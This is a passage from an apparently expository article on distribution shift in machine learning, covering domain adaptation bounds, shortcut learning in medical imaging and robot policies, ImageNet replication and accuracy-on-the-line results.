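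Their paper gives an example where λ is large. Source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. Each rule in the class labels points 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. Suppose there are 1,000 points of each kind. Any stretch of the line contains almost equal numbers of both, so D is only 0.001. No point occurs in both distributions, so no point has two different labels, and the covariate shift assumption holds. For each distribution, some rule in the class makes no errors. But a learner that fits the source data labels every source point 0, and its error on the target is at least 99.9%.

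The example is artificial, but it exposes a weakness in the covariate shift assumption. The assumption restricts labels only for inputs that occur in both distributions, and in a large input space the same input rarely occurs twice. No two X-rays have identical pixels, so almost any labels at hospital B are formally consistent with covariate shift. Requiring a little overlap does not help. The paper notes that one can give every target point a tiny probability in the source, and vice versa, without changing the results. In the density-ratio bound, w is then finite but very large.

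Their paper also considers reweighting, which gives more importance to the training examples that resemble the target. Reweighting can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another, and the learner cannot tell the two tasks apart.

*Impossibility* here means that no method succeeds in every case the assumptions allow. Adaptation often works, as the paper itself says. Stronger assumptions do permit guarantees, but these can require a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the input space gets larger. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often much easier to get than labelled ones. The number of labelled source examples needed is then what the VC dimension would ordinarily require. In other cases, according to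 *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), good adaptation is impossible even with a prohibitively large amount of data from both source and target.

A more recent ICML paper, *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, also proves a lower limit on the error that methods can achieve on new distributions. It identifies conditions under which ordinary training on the pooled source data comes close to this limit, without any estimate of how far the target differs from the sources. This result only compares methods with each other, so if the lower limit is high, a nearly optimal method can still make many errors.

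### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues object that the divergence D is often at its maximum even when transfer is easy. In the cat and dog example, "x" and "x XOR y" never disagree on the training photos and always disagree on the target photos, so D is 1. The bound then allows any error, even though a network that has learned "x" will make no more mistakes than before. In their view, D is "virtually never" small in the cases people care about.

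The objection is fair about the bound's usefulness, but a bound for every rule in the class cannot be any lower, because it has to cover the XOR rule too. A better guarantee must distinguish between rules. Aaronson and colleagues do this by the features a rule uses, calling it k-sparse if its answer depends on at most k of the input's n features. In their model of the grue puzzle, an object has two features, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the second. The grue rule also needs the time, so it is not 1-sparse, and a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules cannot choose it.

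Their basic theorem assumes that the true rule f is k-sparse. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules on any k given features. There is a constant C such that, given at least

C × (d + k × log n) / ε × log(1/δε)

independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Every k-sparse rule h that fits all of the examples has an error of at most ε, both on the source and on any target where the features used by h or by f have the same joint distribution as in the source. All the other features may change arbitrarily.

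The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, then h and f disagree equally often in both. The classical theorem of Blumer and colleagues limits how often they disagree in the source, so the same limit holds in the target. The term k × log n appears because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It is small, about 138 for ten relevant features out of a million.

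A rule that fits the training data can fail on the target even when the features used by the true rule keep their distribution. The true rule uses only x, and cats and dogs may be just as common in the target as in the source. But the XOR rule, which fits every training photo, gets every target photo wrong because it also uses the pixel. If k is 2 or more, the theorem does not rule out that training will produce the XOR rule, and it does not guarantee low error for that rule when the pixel changes.

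A more general version replaces the exact match with the weight ratio r, calculated for the relevant features alone, and allows for labels that no rule in the class fits perfectly. Training then yields a target error of at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε

where opt is the lowest source error that any rule in the class can achieve. This removes D but keeps λ, which nobody can estimate without labels from the target. It also becomes weak as soon as the best rule makes some mistakes. If 3% were the lowest possible error at hospital A and the type of machine were a relevant feature, r would be 1/30, and the bound would be at least 180%.

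Sparsity is a doubtful answer to Goodman. Suppose we describe each object by the time and by a feature that means "emerald" before 2030 and "sapphire" afterwards. The grue rule then uses one feature and the green rule uses two. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account needs the world to come with distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They also prove a version that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, in which a rule may use any k weighted sums of the features. This helps with photos, because no handful of pixels distinguishes a cat from a dog. But it protects only against linear changes of description, and the change in the grue example is not linear. The number of training examples it needs also grows in proportion to k × n, which for ten sums of a million pixels is ten million instead of 138.

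Their experiment used American census survey data from 2024 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The training and validation data covered 81,451 people in California, and the target data covered 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of doubtful relevance to income. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to zero, and varying the penalty produced models that used from 8 to about 700 columns. The results below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on people above the income threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

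| Columns used (average) | Held-out accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns are almost equally accurate on held-out Californians, but in Texas their accuracy differs by more than nine percentage points. Held-out data from California gave no reason to prefer the smaller model.

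This pattern fits the theory but does not confirm it. Aaronson and colleagues compared the distribution of each column separately across the two states, and found that the denser models used columns that differed more. The theorem, however, concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features, and two states can have the same distribution for every column but differ in how the columns are related. The researchers also did not know which features the true rule uses. They therefore describe the result as an association between sparsity and accuracy in Texas, and say that it does not verify the theorem's condition.

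Developers at hospital A would face the same difficulty. They can find out which features their own model uses, at least if it is a simple one, and compare those features in unlabelled images from B, but they cannot do this for the features the true rule uses. Suppose that a certain shadow indicates pneumonia in a patient who is standing but is harmless in one who is lying down, and that every patient in A's training data was standing. A model that looks only at the shadow fits all of A's images. If the shadow is equally common at B, the comparison will show no difference. But if B X-rays its patients lying down, the model will report pneumonia in every healthy patient who has that shadow.

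## Why do models learn rules that hold only in their training data?

Several rules often fit the training data equally well, as "x" and "x XOR y" did for the cats and dogs, and the loss does not favour the one that will still work elsewhere. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training source but not in the target. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan et al., 2026) describes two early examples. Classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard photo collection, could recognise a horse from a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. In a benchmark of questions about images, a program could be right 87% of the time on questions that began "Do you see a ..." by always answering "yes", without using the image.

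Suppose such a tag appears on half of the horse photos and on no others. Shuffling spreads the tagged photos evenly over the training and test sets, so a classifier that uses the tag recognises these horses equally well in both. Unlike memorisation, a shortcut therefore leaves no gap between training and held-out error. Validation can make matters worse. If one candidate model uses the tag and another does not, the first will probably make fewer mistakes on the validation set, so the developers will keep it.

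### Why training favours shortcuts

One reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first and may then learn little else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photo of a vehicle in the bottom half. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks learned to use the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, although the vehicle still matched the label in every image.

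In that experiment, the simple feature was as reliable as the complicated one. But real shortcuts usually have exceptions. For example, not every horse photo has a tag. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why a model would use an unreliable feature when a perfectly reliable one is available and easy to learn. They found two causes, which they call statistical and geometric skew.

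A simplified version of their model illustrates statistical skew. Each X-ray has a shadow s and a corner mark m, both recorded as +1 or −1. The shadow always agrees with the label, and the mark agrees with it on 90% of the images. A linear classifier computes the score

a × s + b × m

and gradient descent adjusts a and b, starting from zero, to lower the cross-entropy. At the first step, every image pushes a upwards, while 90% of the images push b up and 10% push it down. The weight b therefore starts to grow at 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the speed of a. Later it levels off where the two groups balance:

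0.9 × exp(−b) = 0.1 × exp(b), so b = ½ × ln 9 ≈ 1.1

The weight of the shadow, a, grows more and more slowly because images that the classifier already gets right contribute less and less to the gradient. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so reaching a = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching a = 5. With unlimited training the mark would become negligible, but in practice training stops long before then.

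At a = 5 and b = 1.1, the classifier makes no mistakes on images from the source, since the shadow always outweighs the mark. If another hospital's machines show the shadow at a fifth of the contrast, the shadow contributes only 1.0 to the score, less than the mark's 1.1, and the classifier misclassifies every image on which the mark is misleading.

Geometric skew would remain even with unlimited training. In the long run, gradient descent on a linear classifier that can fit all its examples approaches the rule with the smallest weights that still separates every example by a fixed margin. In the example above, this rule gives the mark no weight. But real images vary in how clearly they show the shadow, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate all the examples grow with the number of examples. Suppose separating 10,000 images by their lung features alone takes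 weights of total length 10, but separating only the 1,000 images with a misleading mark takes a length of 4. A rule can then give the mark a weight of 1 and double the lung weights for the exceptions to 8, to make up for the mark's contribution in the wrong direction. On the other 9,000 images, the mark supplies the whole margin, provided the lung features do not point the wrong way. The total length is √(8² + 1²), or about 8.1, which is less than 10. The smallest-weight rule therefore uses the mark, even though the lung features alone can classify every image correctly.

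Nagarajan and colleagues proved their results for linear classifiers and relied on experiments for neural networks, so their account of large networks is plausible but not established. A network that uses a shortcut may also have learned the reliable feature but give it too little weight. Developers can then sometimes fix the network by retraining only its last layer, as a later section explains.

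### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

The best-known medical case is a study of pneumonia detection by Zech and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

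A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two places, the best held-out result in the study. On images from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. The gap seems to be explained by how common pneumonia was at each hospital, since radiologists had reported it in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital almost perfectly, for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

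This makes the shortcut likely but doesn't prove that the pneumonia classifier used it. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers drew new training sets from the same two hospitals and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out result improved but the Indiana result did not. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only about 40 of the images there showed pneumonia (the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

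In 2020, many developers of COVID-19 classifiers created a stronger version of this problem by combining X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection with X-rays of other patients from a different, often older, collection. The source of an image then predicted its label almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

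They also used two methods to look for the image features the networks relied on. One highlighted the pixels that most influenced the answer. The other used a second network to alter an image until it looked like the opposite class, which makes the differences between the classes visible. Both methods indicated that the networks relied partly on the lungs, but also on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. The held-out score of 0.99 measured how well the networks identified which collection an image came from.

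### Equal scores, different rules

Training strongly rewarded Zech's and DeGrave's networks for using one particular shortcut. In other cases, several rules fit the training data equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that have equally low held-out error but behave differently on data from other distributions.

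They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. All fifty had a held-out accuracy close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test photos, the standard deviation was over 2 points. The group reported similar results for medical models, including one for retinal scans that was tested on images from a type of camera absent from its training data.

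A developer who trains one model and checks it on held-out data has in effect picked one of the fifty at random. Training several copies and comparing their predictions on unlabelled target data can expose the problem, but agreement is weak evidence of safety, because fifty pneumonia classifiers that all rely on recognising the hospital would also agree.

Differences in training settings have a similar effect. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab trained about 12,000 networks with randomly chosen settings, such as the size of each training step. For one task, they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and tested them on digits at other angles. Networks with higher held-out accuracy tended to do better at the new angles, but results still varied widely among networks with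 the same held-out accuracy. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues did little to explain which networks did well. Some generalised well even though their internal features made source and target images easy to tell apart.

### The LIBERO robot benchmark

The clearest recent evidence about shortcuts comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers commonly test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites. By 2025 many VLAs completed over 90% of the tasks.

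The test differs very little from the training data. It uses the same instructions, objects and goals as the demonstrations, with only slight changes in the starting positions (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes. In the LIBERO-Object suite, the position of the object to be picked up varies by at most 1.9 cm between the starting states of a task, and across all ten tasks the object starts in one of only two places. A policy can therefore learn to associate "salad dressing" with a place on the table.

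*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, changing one aspect of the tests at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the policies.

| Policy | Original test | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
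| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to make little use of its instruction. Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, and when Fei and colleagues deleted it, the policy's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw the same behaviour when the instruction was a string of random letters. When they removed the salad dressing from the table, the arm closed its gripper on the empty place where the bottle usually stood. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely in their tests of changed positions, though a newer policy, π0.5, succeeded in 38% of attempts in one suite.

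Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, which is questionable for the camera because they moved it by as much as 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away. Jiang and colleagues object more generally that these altered tests lie outside the training distribution, so a lower score may only mean that a policy generalises poorly. That objection is fair, and it is probably the safer reading of the camera results, because an arm can miss when the policy misjudges distances from the new angle, even if the policy has not learned a shortcut. The tests with changed instructions and moved objects are harder to explain that way, because the arm moves competently to the wrong place, specifically where the object stood in training.

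Jiang and colleagues left the benchmark unchanged and trained a small policy, with about 90 million parameters, that receives the task's number instead of the written instruction. It completed 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% of the tasks in the four LIBERO suites, within one percentage point of the best published result in three of them. They tuned the policy separately for each suite and reported the best of several versions. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, cites a policy with only 0.54 million parameters that reaches 95.1%. A policy can therefore score high on LIBERO without understanding language, though Jiang and colleagues point out that a high-scoring policy may still understand it. The same design scored 18.8% on RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks with more varied scenes, where the best published result was 79.2%.

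They also drew new starting states for LIBERO from the program that had generated the original ones. Over 10,000 attempts per policy, success rates changed by less than a percentage point. So although the policies failed when the salad dressing was in a different position, their published scores were accurate estimates of success on LIBERO's own distribution, as expected from Hoeffding's inequality.

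### A sound rule hidden behind a shortcut

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of π0.5 to find out why it reaches for the wrong place. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. By a strict count, it closed on the requested object in 29 of 200 attempts, and it usually went to that object's old location. Yet the model still tracked the requested object. The parts of the network that process the object's name gave more weight to the patch of the image where it now stood.

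In π0.5, an instruction can affect the arm's movements directly or by changing how the network processes the image. The researchers blocked each pathway in turn. The gripper closed on the moved object in 64 attempts when they blocked the direct pathway, but never when they blocked the pathway through the image. The network had evidently learned both a sound rule, "go to where the object is", and a shortcut, "go to where objects of this name were in training", and it usually followed the shortcut.

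Blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference in the original scenes, because both rules lead to the same place there. The policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. With moved objects, removing the shortcut only partly solved the problem, and the policy still failed in 136 of 200 attempts.

Other policies used different shortcuts. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the location for the scene's original task, regardless of the instruction. Like π0.5, π0 went to where the requested object had been in training, but its attention did not follow the object when it moved, and blocking either pathway did not help.

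Policies can learn the wrong rule even when object positions vary more than they do in LIBERO. Li and colleagues used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator whose training demonstrations scatter the blocks over an area of 56 by 13 cm. Remembering a position is useless there, but the demonstrations have another regularity. In the tasks with coloured blocks, the scripted arm always handles the red block first. The researchers told six policies trained on these tasks to pick up the blue block. Together, five of them made 100 attempts and never moved the blue block first. In 99 of those attempts, they moved the red block. The sixth, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 attempts after training on the same demonstrations. The policies differ in design and in what they had learned beforehand, so this comparison is less controlled than D'Amour's comparison of random seeds. It does establish that the demonstrations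 allowed a policy to learn either to follow the instruction or to move the red block first.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) adds a useful control by leaving the familiar LIBERO scenes unchanged and instructing the policy to do a different task that is possible in them. It reports separately how often the policy follows the new instruction and how often it reverts to the task from training. Li and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that policies revert to the trained task.

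Newer policies' success rates drop less on average when the tasks are changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that completes 98.2% of the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% of those in LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 scores 2.1 points lower on LIBERO-Plus, at about 86%, yet a policy from the same family usually reached for the wrong place when Zhang and colleagues swapped two objects. An average over the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus can hide a shortcut, just as an average over ordinary test images can.

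### When a shortcut is useful

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the target. If a model will be used only where the feature remains predictive, ignoring it wastes information. Suppose a hospital has two wards of equal size, with pneumonia in 60% of the patients in one and 2% in the other. As in an earlier example, a shadow appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A classifier that uses only the shadow has an error of 16% in the first ward and 10.2% in the second, or 13.1% on average. If each ward puts its own mark on its images, a classifier can use the shadow in the first ward and always answer "no pneumonia" in the second, where even a patient with the shadow has only a 14% chance of the disease. This lowers the average error to 9%.

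At another hospital the two marks might have the opposite meanings. The classifier that relies on them would then have an error of 60% in the ward with more pneumonia and 35.1% on average, while the one that uses only the shadow would still have 13.1%. Relying on the marks gives fewer mistakes overall if they are reversed in fewer than about 16% of the places where people use the classifier. Developers rarely know that share, and a lower average error across hospitals does not help patients at a hospital where the marks are reversed.

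Zech's results show the same trade-off in real data. The classifier that could exploit the difference between hospitals also had the best held-out score. In π0.5, by contrast, the shortcut barely helped even in the familiar scenes, so there was little reason to keep it.

The right test also depends on how the robot will be used. A factory robot that always picks up the same part from the same tray needs no instructions, so remembering the location works well. But if a robot is meant to follow instructions, success in a single scene may not show that it does. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the policies usually picked up the smaller of two blocks regardless of the instruction. They succeeded in 77.0% of attempts in the scene where the instruction was to pick up the smaller block. In a scene where the instruction was to pick up the block on the plate, they tended to pick up the one beside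 it and succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts.

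## How much accuracy is lost on new real-world data, and do large pretrained models lose less?

Researchers designed many of the tests in the last section to expose a shortcut, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy models usually lose. A milder test uses a new test set that its makers tried to keep as similar to the old one as possible.

### A second ImageNet test set

ImageNet contains photos in 1,000 categories. Its makers gathered photos from Flickr and similar sources, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the right object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process with Flickr photos from around the same years to collect 10,000 new test images. They also collected 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories. Models from about a decade of research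 were less accurate on the new test images than on the original ones, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10.

Let S be the old test set, a sample from P, and let T be the new one, a sample from a possibly different distribution Q. The increase in error is then a sum of three parts:

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R_T(f) − R_Q(f)]

The change in a model f's error from the old test set S to the new test set T, R_T(f) − R_S(f), is the sum of three differences. R_T(f) − R_Q(f) comes from chance in which images were sampled for the new test set, and is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images. R_P(f) − R_S(f) comes from overuse of the old test set, on which researchers had tuned their models for years. R_Q(f) − R_P(f) comes from distribution shift, the difference between the distribution P behind the old test set and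 the distribution Q behind the new one.

If overuse were to blame, one would expect the newest models to lose the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. In fact the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less. The ImageNet results lie close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so an extra point on the old test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that overuse was an unlikely cause, although they could not exclude that it had cost every model about the same amount.

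The researchers suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. Each candidate photo has a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its category. The main new test set had an average selection frequency of 73%, close to the 71% they measured for the old one. When they chose photos with an average of 85%, the models lost only 3.2 points, and with an average of 93%, they did 2.1 points better than on the old test set. All these photos came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed wrong labels by hand.

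A simple model of theirs shows how harder images would affect accuracy. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. On this scale, accuracy on one test set is a straight-line function of accuracy on the other. If the difficulties are equally spread out in both, harder images lower every classifier's probit by the same amount. A reduction of 0.35 reproduces the ImageNet results fairly well:

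| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Predicted by subtracting 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the old test set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method without deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

For models at least as accurate as AlexNet, the predicted losses shrink as accuracy rises, so harder images alone can raise the slope above 1. Overfitting would lower it, so a slope of 1.11 could result from both. AlexNet did 1.4 points better than predicted and PNASNet 0.4 points worse, so these figures would also be consistent with a point or two of overfitting in the newer models.

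Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the new test set was matched to the old one. Only about ten workers had judged each photo, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. If you flip each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time, even though it is fair. Similarly, a Flickr photo's measured frequency of 75% is probably partly due to luck, because most photos in the unfiltered pool are worse. An ImageNet photo with the same measurement has already passed one selection, so its true frequency is more likely to be above 75%.

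Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers whether each photo matched its label. On average, 85.2% said yes for the old photos and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photos were harder for people to recognise too. Reweighting the new photos by these measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 judgements per photo are still noisy, and after a statistical correction for that noise, they estimated the drop at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

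The models' accuracy is still 11.7 points lower on the new photos, but a known difference in difficulty now explains most of that loss. The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Because the slope no longer clearly exceeds 1, it is weaker evidence against overfitting from repeated use of the original test set. Such overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could further differences in how the images were selected. For example, the 2019 workers may have applied different standards from the original workers, and only the old images were approved by both groups.

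### New hospitals

Outside such experiments, nobody tries to match the target data to the source data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles benchmarks from shifts that occur in actual use. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photos from automatic cameras, and the test photos come from cameras not used in training. In FMoW, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classifies images from 2016 to 2018, and its score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that stains and photographs its slides differently.

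In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on Camelyon17. Models that were 95% accurate on held-out tissue from the training hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites gave a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside studies, covering about 920,000 cases, and reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level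 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, individual outside evaluations had found values from 0.47 to 0.83.

Only part of this gap comes from moving to new hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other possible causes. Internal and outside studies may have used different definitions of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so these orders predict sepsis well in past records but are of little use for an early warning.

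Wong and colleagues compared the original model with its 2022 successor on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems, and the successor's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the successor, so there was little sign of a loss this time. Each system had first tuned the new model on its own past patients, which probably helped. It is unclear how much, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method.

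Even after tuning, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. The highest AUC came from MetroHealth in Cleveland, where sepsis was rarest and the typical visit lasted about five hours. This may be partly because patients who go home after a few hours are easy to rank below patients with sepsis.

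### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that losses are often much more regular than on Camelyon17. They trained over 3,000 models and used the same procedure for each pair of distributions:

1. Train many models on the source, varying the design, the settings, the amount of data and the training time.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out source data and on target data.
3. Convert both accuracies to probits, plot each model as a point, and fit a straight line.

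How well the line fits is measured by R², the share of the variation in target results that it accounts for.

| Source and target | R² |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, and the new ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, and photos of the same ten categories from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| FMoW, older and newer satellite images | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
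| CIFAR-10, and the same photos with random noise added to every pixel | 0.44 |

Where the fit is good, a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy almost exactly, though the two can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, fall on the same line between source and target accuracy as modern networks. Training for longer or on more source data only moves a model along this line.

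The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues would not lead anyone to expect this, because the models could be scattered anywhere within them. Miller and colleagues therefore offered a simple theory. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input is a point in a space of d dimensions. The inputs for each label form a round cloud with centre y × μ and spread σ. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x, where θ is a direction of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the target, the centres move to y × (αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

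Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero and the last term nearly disappears. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source has about 87.5% on the target.

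The derivation requires Δ to be unrelated to θ. A shortcut violates this because the change from source to target is then in a direction the model relies on. Models that rely on it to different degrees can have the same source accuracy and very different target accuracy, as D'Amour's fifty copies of one network did on pixelated photos. Nobody has shown that this explains the variation in target accuracy on Camelyon17, but Miller and colleagues found that training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced that variation without eliminating it.

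They had more success explaining the noisy CIFAR-10 photos. Their theory predicts a straight line when the noise varies most in the directions in which the photos vary most. Ordinary pixel noise is equally strong in every direction, so it swamps features that vary little between photos and particularly harms the models that use them. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photos, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

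### Lines that reverse or mislead

Source and target accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong training labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. Suppose some training X-rays from hospital A are mislabeled, and the margins of A's images are almost black. A flexible model can fit the wrong labels by giving large weights to tiny differences in the margins. This does little harm on new images from A, because their margins are almost black too. As training continues, the model gets better at reading the lungs, so its accuracy at A rises, but the weights on the margins also keep growing. If the margins at hospital B are bright and varied, they can then affect the model's output more than the lungs do, and accuracy at B falls.

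A high R² can also be an artefact. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, predicted whether people in five US states and Puerto Rico earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a language model to convert each person's census record into a list of numbers and trained classifiers on these lists. Many of the classifiers collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. If, for example, 60% of people in the source and 85% in the target earn less than the threshold, every classifier that always answers "less" scores exactly 60% on the source and 85% on the target. If the working classifiers all score around 78% on the source and 80% on the target, a line through the two clusters fits very well, even if source accuracy does not predict target accuracy among the working classifiers. This line slopes downwards, but with some other proportions it would slope upwards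 and look like accuracy on the line.

Adding source data does not always reduce error on the target. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained small networks to tell birds from cats in photos that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees, then tested the networks at other angles. As the training set grew, the error fell steadily for small shifts, but at large rotations it stayed fairly high and did not fall steadily.

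Whether a line fits well therefore has to be checked for each pair of distributions, which requires labelled target data. Predicting a single model's accuracy without labels is even harder, and *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that current methods generally fail on natural shifts.

### Pretrained models and effective robustness

Once there is a line, one can ask whether any model does better than it predicts. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line:

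effective robustness = target accuracy − target accuracy predicted from source accuracy

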